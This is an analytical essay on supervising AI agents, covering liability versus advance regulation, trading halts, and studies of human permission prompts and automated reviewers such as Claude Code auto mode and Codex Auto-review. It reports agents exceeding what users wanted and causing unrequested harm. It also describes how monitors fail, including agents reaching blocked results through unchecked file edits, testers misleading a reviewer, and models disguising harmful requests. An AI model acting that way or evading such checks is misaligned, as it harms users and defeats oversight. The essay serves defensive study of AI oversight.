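Every hold delays some legitimate actions, so a company would often prefer to let its agents act and repair the mistakes later. Much of the law works this way. Drivers don't need permission for each journey, but they have to pay if they injure someone, which gives them a reason to take care. Drug companies, however, must test a medicine and get approval before they sell it. Economists call controls that apply before the harm *ex ante* and remedies that follow it *ex post*.

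### What decides between them

The standard comparison of liability after harm with regulation beforehand is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Shavell (1983; final version 1984). He asks whether a public authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He concludes that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct restrictions.

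A company that deploys agents usually knows more about what they do than a regulator does. It chose their tasks and tools, and it can read their logs. Shavell (1983) formalizes the argument in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, where regulation alone doesn't reduce risk by the right amount because of the regulator's lack of knowledge. A rule that required human approval for every deletion would be too strict for an agent that deletes temporary files, and might be too lax for one with access to the only copy of a hospital's records.

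But the developer knows more than the deploying company about how the model fails, and in the PocketOS case the hosting company was better placed to know that a deletion through its API took effect at once. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, warns that developers may try to escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the particular way an agent injured someone. It argues that developers make agents opaque by choosing accuracy and efficiency over predictability, so courts should make it easier for injured people to establish that the developer owed them a duty of care. If courts don't, developers will have less reason to act on what they know, and the case for rules in advance will be stronger.

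Ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a small company has $1 million in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the company's expected liability is only $10,000, so it has no financial reason to buy a $50,000 safeguard that would remove the risk. Companies can also arrange to be unable to pay. In July 1990, as the United States prepared to lift limits on liability for oil spills, the Wall Street Journal reported that an international oil company had begun parking title to oil in transit with a firm controlled by a fugitive trader. A company could similarly run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

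Liability also deters little harm if injured people never sue. They may not know who harmed them. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to connect it with its own agents, and an outsider without OpenAI's records might have taken much longer. Or each person may lose too little to bother suing, like the recipients of an unwanted advertisement. If only one victim in four recovered damages, courts would have to award four times the harm to give the company the right incentive. Better logs would help, because they make it easier to prove which agent did what and on whose behalf.

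The best practical argument for waiting until something goes wrong is that it requires less checking. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm occurs, while courts examine someone's care only after an accident. If a person needs 30 seconds to check a tool call, checking 10,000 of them takes 83 hours, whereas investigating the two that went wrong might take a day. This advantage is much smaller when checks are automated, because software can compare a payment with a spending limit in a fraction of a second, at almost no cost.

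By these standards, correction afterwards is adequate for much of what agents do. If an agent spoils a draft marketing plan, the company knows the work, bears the loss itself and can easily afford it. Correction afterwards is less adequate when an agent moves strangers' money, especially if its operator has few assets. Some harms can't be fully compensated however rich the defendant is. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* models cases in which victims can receive only partial compensation, for example because they have died. In those cases, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with safety rules.

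### Why the law often uses both

Drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine, and they also face lawsuits if it injures someone. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) offers a reason for using both that doesn't depend on bankruptcy or on victims failing to sue. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if its precautions fell short of what a court later considers reasonable. With a new technology, such as genetic engineering in the paper's example, the company can't be sure what the court will consider reasonable.

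Let *x* be the company's level of precaution, *C(x)* its cost, and *A(x)* the expected harm that remains. Society is best off when *C(x) + A(x)* is as small as possible. The company instead minimises

*C(x) + R(x) × A(x)*

where *R(x)* is the probability that a court will find its precautions inadequate. This has two effects, which pull in opposite directions. The company discounts the harm, because it may not have to pay for it. But extra precaution also lowers the chance of being liable at all, which may lead the company to take more care than is worthwhile.

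The table illustrates both effects with invented figures, in thousands of dollars, for a company deciding how thoroughly to test an agent.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost: very uncertain standard | Company's expected cost: fairly clear standard | Company's expected cost: very uncertain standard plus a minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
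| Light | 10 | 100 | 110 | **65** | 110 | 110 |
| Medium | 35 | 70 | **105** | 70 | 70 | **99** |
| Heavy | 60 | 60 | 120 | 87 | **60** | 109 |

Medium testing is best for society. If the legal standard is very uncertain, the chance of liability might fall only from 55% with light testing to 50% with medium and 45% with heavy. More testing gives the company little protection, so it chooses light testing. If the standard is fairly clear, the chances might be 100%, 50% and 0% for the same three levels, and the company overspends on heavy testing to avoid liability.

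Now suppose the standard is very uncertain and a regulator requires at least light testing. The company knows that a court won't accept less than the rule requires and may demand more. In the model, the company therefore drops the lower standards from its forecast, which raises the chances of liability to 100%, 91% and 82%. Medium testing becomes the cheapest choice, even though the required minimum is well below the best level. Kolstad and colleagues show more generally that when a safety rule usefully supplements liability, it should normally be less strict than if it were the only control. When companies are already overspending, adding a rule makes matters worse.

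The result depends on how courts treat compliance. If meeting the minimum were a complete defence, the company would do only light testing. The original proof also had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by adding what they call a mild premise.

The legal standard of care for AI agents is probably closer to the uncertain case, since courts have decided so little about them. That would favour a modest set of requirements, such as usable logs and a stop control that acts on the software instead of the model, with liability for companies that ought to have done more. The requirements wouldn't need to describe ideal supervision, which nobody knows how to define yet.

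### Paying for a mistake in advance

Requiring security in advance addresses the risk that someone who causes harm can't pay for it. When a US federal court grants a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, Rule 65(c) requires the party who asked for it to post a bond, in an amount the court considers proper, to compensate anyone the order wrongly restrains.

*The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* (Crouch, 2026) explains how injunction bonds work. The plaintiff pays a surety company an annual premium, usually a small percentage of the bond, and rarely hands over cash for the bond itself. The surety promises the court that it will pay up to the full amount. If the defendant had the right to do what the court forbade, it proves its actual losses and collects from the surety by filing a motion in the same case. The surety then recovers the money from the plaintiff, so it bears the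 loss only if the plaintiff can't pay.

A wrongly restrained defendant ordinarily has no claim for damages without a bond. Even with one, the Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 214 Injunctions* explains, damages are limited to the amount of the bond unless the defendant can prove malicious prosecution, so the size of the bond is crucial. When a court halted sales of a generic version of the heart drug Plavix in 2006, the generic manufacturer, Apotex, asked for a $4 billion bond, and the court set it at $400 million.

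Bray says that courts often disregard the requirement. How strictly they apply it depends partly on the region. In some regions a judge may set the amount at zero, but the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware and New Jersey, treats a bond as almost mandatory. In July 2026 a federal appeals court applied the Third Circuit's rule to another generic drug. The trial judge had blocked Hetero from launching the drug and waived the bond, calling the company's potential losses speculative and warning that a multi-million-dollar bond would deter people from going to court. The appeals court upheld the injunction but sent the case back for the judge to set a bond.

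Waivers are especially controversial when people sue the government. Grassley, a Republican senator, complained in a letter to the Attorney General that judges had routinely issued nationwide orders against the Trump administration without the required bond. *Preserving Preliminary Relief* (2026) argues, by contrast, that stricter bond requirements would keep vulnerable people from challenging unlawful government action.

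A case from the Virgin Islands shows why judges want some discretion over the size of bonds. An oil refinery had contaminated St. Croix residents' water tanks, and the residents asked a court to make the refinery's owner continue its free bottled-water programme. *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* (2026) recounts that the judge set a bond of $50,000, which he acknowledged was minimal compared with the cost of the water. The Third Circuit agreed that a court may reduce a bond if the plaintiffs can't post the full amount and the court has weighed the hardships on both sides. The article supports this approach because a full bond would have denied water to people who had already shown that they needed it. But if the order had proved wrong, the refinery's owner would have had to bear nearly all of its loss.

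The defendant can instead post a no-injunction bond and continue what it was doing. In a 1929 lawsuit by Hazeltine against the radio manufacturer Atwater Kent, Atwater Kent agreed to post a bond to secure any damages Hazeltine might recover. The court told Hazeltine, in a passage Bray quotes, that "he who asks equity must do equity".

The deposit suggested earlier for an agent's disputed payments would need to cover their total, because an agent can make 200 payments in ten minutes and a deposit large enough for only one of them would give little protection. If an operator deposited $50,000 with a neutral party, its agent could pay suppliers without a hold as long as its disputed and unsettled payments together came to less than $50,000. A supplier or customer who proved that a payment was mistaken would collect from the deposit.

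Insurance would tie up less money, but it would give operators less reason to be careful unless the premium depended on their precautions. The surety on a bond reclaims what it pays out, so the plaintiff still bears the cost of its own mistake, whereas an insurer normally absorbs the loss. An insurer that could inspect an agent's permissions and logs might charge less for an agent that can't delete backups. Required deposits might also be too expensive for small operators with safe agents, which is the drawback that worried the judges in St. Croix.

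### Why merger control moved ahead of the merger

Correcting mistakes afterwards proved inadequate in American antitrust law. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but before 1976 most companies didn't have to tell the government about a merger in advance. The authorities could ask a court to block a merger. However, they often learned of it too late to prepare a case, and then had to sue to break up the merged company.

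By the time a court ruled against a merger, the companies had usually combined their management, closed duplicate plants and shared their secrets. Lawyers compare separating them to unscrambling eggs. El Paso Natural Gas acquired a rival, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, in 1957, and the government sued the same year. The Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the business "without delay" in 1964. The separation took until 1974, and El Paso had the benefit of the merger for most of those 17 years. The economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 merger cases in a 1969 article, *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?*, and judged that in most of them the government had won in court without effectively restoring competition.

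The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to large mergers to notify the government and wait before completing them. The usual wait is 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders. During this time officials can ask for more documents, which extends the wait until a set period after the companies supply them. Once the wait ends, the companies may merge without the government's approval. To stop them, the government must persuade a court.

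The waiting period gave the authorities time to review a merger while the two companies were still separate. It also removed the companies' incentive to merge quickly and then prolong the lawsuit, because they could no longer benefit from the merger in the meantime. Most deals face only the short delay, since officials ask for more documents in only a few percent of cases. The ten-minute hold on deletions in the earlier example works similarly.

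Small mergers remain exempt from notification, and in 2001 Congress raised the main size threshold to $50 million. Thomas Wollmann (2019) found in *Stealth Consolidation* that mergers between competitors then increased among the newly exempt deals. These mergers were still illegal if they harmed competition, and the government could have challenged them afterwards. The most likely explanation is that companies didn't expect the government to notice. A company that reviews only its agents' large transactions should also sample the small ones, in case harmful actions accumulate below the limit.

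### When trading programs outran their supervisors

Merger officials have weeks to decide. Stock markets are a closer comparison for AI agents, because by 2010 trading programs were already acting far faster than anyone could follow.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with markets already falling, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to a report published that September by staff of the two federal market regulators, the program was designed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the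 volume, so the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The control triggered because the next trades would have moved the price too far, so nobody had to know what was causing the fall or decide to intervene. The pause gave programs and traders time to place new buy orders, but not enough time for a person to investigate. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single episode can't show what would have happened without it.

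The pause covered only the futures. Many firms had switched off their programs for trading individual stocks, leaving few realistic offers to buy, and some shares sold for a penny. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. They could do this because share trades then took three days to settle. But the 60% cutoff was arbitrary, and the exchanges chose it after the event. Somebody who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price got nothing back. A trader who had bought shares at a very low price and quickly resold them at a higher but still abnormal one could lose the purchase and still be bound by the sale.

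In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a further safeguard, the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block an order that would take a customer or the broker over a financial limit, or whose price or size looks like an error. This is a form of pre-authorization, because people set the limits in advance and software applies them to each order with very little delay.

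Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, was subject to that rule when it installed new software for the morning of 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. When orders arrived, they activated an obsolete function on that server. The function kept sending out new orders because it no longer registered that the original ones were complete. In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It lost over $460 million.

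According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the problem was obvious, engineers tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the obsolete function on those servers too. They were trying to stop the problem before they understood it, and their correction increased the damage.

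Correcting the trades afterwards did little to help Knight. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. In the other stocks, people had traded with Knight at ordinary prices and were entitled to rely on those trades. Knight survived only because investors supplied $400 million within days.

A limit applied in advance could have prevented most of the loss. Knight's faulty orders accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any control that could block an order. Knight ended up with unintended positions of several billion dollars, and the SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the market access rule. Companies can make the same mistake with an AI agent if they put its budget in its instructions or on a dashboard but don't have the payment system enforce it.

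### Do trading halts calm a market?

After the 2010 crash, regulators extended automatic halts to individual stocks. Since 2013, a mechanism called limit up–limit down has prevented trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. Separate rules halt trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

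Trading halts occur when a market is already turbulent, so it is hard to tell whether they calm it. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin (1994) therefore compared halts with periods in which the same stock's price moved by a similar amount without a halt. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after the comparison periods, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The halted stocks may have had more important news arriving, a difference the comparison couldn't fully remove, but the result doesn't support the idea that halts calm a market.

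Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) reached a more mixed conclusion in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, a study of the individual-stock halts introduced after the 2010 crash. Volatility and trading costs rose after a pause, but pauses also tended to interrupt price trends and helped prices reflect the available information. That may be a better standard for judging a pause, because a pause is meant to improve the decisions that follow it. Pauses don't always achieve this. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Many securities were halted repeatedly because trading often resumed before there were enough orders to produce a sensible price.

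Halts may also hasten the selling they are supposed to prevent. If investors expect trading to stop at a 7% fall, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 5% or 6%, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model in which the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile near the threshold, so a halt becomes more likely.

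China's experience fits the theory. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The market triggered both halts on 4 January, the first day of the scheme, and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after it began. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening. The two thresholds were so close together that investors who hadn't sold before the first halt had a strong reason to sell as soon as it ended.

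The American halts of March 2020 are evidence on the other side. Falls of 7% halted the whole market four times that month, but it never fell to the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. Its members had helped to design and run the system, so they had a stake in that conclusion, but the wide gap between the American thresholds does give traders less reason to rush after the first halt.

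A magnet effect requires somebody who can see the halt coming and gains by acting first. Most agents that cause damage by mistake have no such motive. But an agent pursuing a goal might do its most consequential work early if it knows it will lose access after its tenth deletion, or at 5 p.m. The market studies can't show whether agents behave like this, so it would have to be tested. A company worried about it could apply the spending or deletion limit to each action from the start, as the market access rule does, so that the agent would gain nothing by hurrying.

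## Does human approval before each action work?

Requiring a person to approve each action is the strictest form of pre-authorization, but it prevents harm only if the reviewer recognizes the bad requests. In the largest test so far, reviewers missed most of them.

### What happens at a permission prompt

Researchers have mostly studied prompts in coding agents, where the sequence is roughly this:

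1. The model requests a tool call, such as a command that deletes a folder.
2. The surrounding program compares the request with its rules. It allows some actions at once, such as reading a file, and refuses any that a rule forbids.
3. If no rule decides the matter, the program holds the call and shows the command to the user.
4. The user approves the command, approves it along with similar ones in future, or rejects it.
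5. The program runs the command or tells the model that the user refused, and the agent continues.

Claude Code asked for the user's approval before each action by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing that approval with an automated check called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan.

A court normally lets people carry on until somebody gives it a reason to intervene. A permission prompt reverses that default by stopping every action until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer usually has no reason to be suspicious, and nobody argues against the request.

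The prompt may also leave out the most important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

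*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even an expert couldn't decide whether to approve a command from the prompt alone. A user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one project the standard clean-up command deletes only those files, but in another, where somebody has defined it differently, the identically worded command deletes the source code and its history.

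### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

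| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have made almost no difference. If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

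Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early on.

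The low stakes probably explain some of the rest. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing from a deletion, and people who know an environment exists only for a study may reasonably assume that nothing in it can do real damage. The experiment therefore can't show that a company's engineers would approve 86% of dangerous commands on their own live database. It is better evidence that a prompt alone doesn't make people read carefully.

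### What happens in real use

In Anthropic's production data, which come from people doing their own work, users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests, because most are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, described below, does not get tired, and it approved 99.1% of the requests in one sample of real use.

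The comparison of harm is more informative. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Agents caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

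The published figures can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks, their experience or the value of what the agent could reach. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safety system flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. The rates of serious harm would then be 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

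Two surveys suggest that many people are careless with their own agents too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

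Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents, so telling reviewers about past incidents probably won't make them more careful.

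People did much better in an experiment with simpler prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

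Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and participants had no other work to do. The experiment can't show which of these conditions mattered most, and the actions it used were milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Still, it suggests that people can review an agent's actions reasonably well when the requests are few and easy to understand.

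### How often does the automated reviewer err?

Auto mode's 89% means little without its rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that blocked everything would also catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives that rate for an earlier version and explains how the system works. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

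The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged.

The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions, so the complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

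Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks, because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 8 and wrongly block about 40. Anthropic limits the disruption by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

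The classifier did far worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on tasks whose permitted scope was deliberately unclear. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones and missed 70.3% of those that went too far. Counting actions that never reached the classifier, the system missed 81.0% of those that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip the check, and an agent could often edit a file to get the same result as a command the classifier might have blocked. These error rates don't apply to ordinary work, but edits inside the project folder skip the check there too.

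Automated reviewers also have trouble with commands whose text hides their effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a program that secretly destroyed a file, and 102 "safe twins" with the same command and a harmless program. When they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, it blocked commands in only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

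The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated environment. A reviewing model then receives a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, while the same model without the report blocked 61.8%. Human reviewers would probably benefit from such reports too, though the experiment tested only models. The method can't preview a payment or an email without a simulated recipient, because the real effect occurs outside the isolated environment.

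Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But he points out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through in Anthropic's own test, and he wants more independent evidence that it can resist attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

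### What a queue does to a careful reviewer

Even a reviewer who reads everything has limited capacity. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds on average, so that one person can handle 120 an hour. If requests arrive at random and the time needed for each also varies randomly, standard queueing theory gives the average time from a request to its decision:

*average time in hours = 1 ÷ (hourly capacity − hourly requests)*

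| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 30 minutes |

Going from 108 requests an hour to 118 adds less than 10% to the work but makes the average wait six times as long. This happens because random arrivals come in bursts, and a reviewer who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog. At 120 an hour, the queue tends to keep growing, so its length has no stable average.

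The formula assumes that requests keep arriving no matter how long the queue gets. In practice, an agent waiting for an answer usually makes no further requests, so the queue would stop growing once enough agents were idle. But the company would then have lost much of the speed it used agents for.

A reviewer can also reduce delays by skimming. If the reviewer spends 20 seconds per request instead of 30, capacity rises to 180 an hour, and the average time to a decision at 118 requests an hour falls from 30 minutes to less than one. A manager who measures only delay would see a large improvement, even if the reviewer had stopped noticing dangerous requests.

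Reviewing fewer actions helps much more than reading faster. An agent that makes a call every 3 seconds makes 1,200 an hour, ten times what one person can review. If only irreversible calls needed approval, and they were 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's earlier sample, each agent would produce about 10 requests an hour. One reviewer could then serve 11 agents with an average wait of about five minutes, if software could reliably identify the irreversible calls.

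### Approving plans and setting standing limits

Having the user approve a plan before the agent starts can reduce the number of requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, perhaps because a plan explains what the agent is trying to do. But people may also reject a plan because they want to improve it, so the rejection rates don't measure how well people spot danger.

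Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. A plan to "remove unused files" also leaves the agent to decide which files are unused. Approval therefore protects against wrong goals better than against mistakes in carrying them out, unless software also checks each action against the plan.

A company can also authorize a whole class of actions in advance. It might let an agent pay approved suppliers up to $500 each until Friday, with software enforcing those limits. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the software should check every tool call against what the person delegated, because a password issued at the start usually permits far more than the task requires.

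They identify limits on accumulated actions as a major unsolved problem. An agent limited to $500 per payment could make 200 payments of $499 in ten minutes, spending $99,800 without breaking the limit. A $5,000 cap on total payments would prevent that, but only if payments from every system that can pay suppliers count towards the same total. Disclosures of information are harder to cap, because several that are harmless on their own may together reveal a secret.

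OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a standing authorization for the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. The agent can connect to expected internet addresses but not to prohibited ones, and it needs a person's approval only for unfamiliar ones.

Individual users often write much looser rules. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that started Python or a similar program, which in practice permits nearly anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, so actions that aren't checked automatically would often not be checked at all.

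Other people are reluctant to commit in advance. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted. This group blocked only about 40% of those actions, fewer than the people who had decided on every action individually. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time. For consequences most people would never want, a default of "never" would probably protect them better than asking them to write their own rules.

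### Escalating a few cases to a person

In OpenAI's version of automated review, called Auto-review, Codex can edit files and run commands freely inside a sandbox. A request goes to a separate reviewing agent only if it would otherwise have needed a person's approval, such as a command that needs wider permissions or an edit outside the permitted folders.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to proceed in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. At 30 seconds per request, a person would need six hours to review all 720 but only 90 seconds to review the 3 that reached the user.

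The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. But testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, and it never reviews actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it wouldn't protect against a model that was hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent.

An automated reviewer may also make the same mistake for thousands of users on the same day if it wrongly classifies one kind of command as safe, whereas careless human reviewers would make somewhat different mistakes. A reviewer with high average accuracy could therefore still fail for many users at once.

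### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to do their own jobs while judging the agent's steps and anticipating the consequences of each step. Agents produce plans, logs and explanations faster than anyone can absorb them, so users take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. As the agent takes over more of the work, users also get less practice at doing it themselves.

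The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it needs help. Mitchell and her co-authors add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success, training may favour agents that present confident, oversimplified summaries. Such summaries are easy to approve, and approving them weakens the reviewer's judgement further.

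They propose several remedies. A reviewer might record their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Agents could present related changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgement. Employers could require breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for speed and separate reviewing from jobs that benefit from approval.

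Much of the evidence for the argument comes from other kinds of automation and from chatbots, and the proposed combination of remedies is largely untested on agents. Some of the remedies would also lengthen the queue. If an extra question added 15 seconds to every request, a reviewer who could handle 120 requests an hour would handle only 80 and could no longer keep up with 108, so extra questions are practical only for a small share of requests.

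The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act, often partway through a long plan. Agents are also changing quickly, so people have little time to adapt. That seems right about individual prompts, but it doesn't show that people should remain the first reviewers of every action.

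The case for automated review is stronger for routine commands. In Anthropic's test, it was much better at spotting clear dangers and wasn't affected by fatigue, and people under ordinary conditions already approve many requests without reading them. The paper also recommends automated checks and limits on what agents may do without approval, so the two positions overlap.

It is harder to settle who should decide the remaining cases. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But testers in its own experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so there is little reason to trust users' reviews if they see only another ordinary prompt. Bainbridge's irony also applies, because someone who sees three requests in 10,000 actions may know little about what the agent has been doing.

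Review would work better if the person had a description of the action's effects, enough time and some familiarity with the system. There is modest evidence for the first. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. They may just have been more careful, but a diff does give a reviewer something specific to check.

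### Planting errors to test attention

A company can measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting requests they should reject. Mitchell and her co-authors call these canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. Anthropic's experiment used essentially this method and shows how to do it safely, by changing only what the reviewer sees so that approving a planted request runs nothing dangerous.

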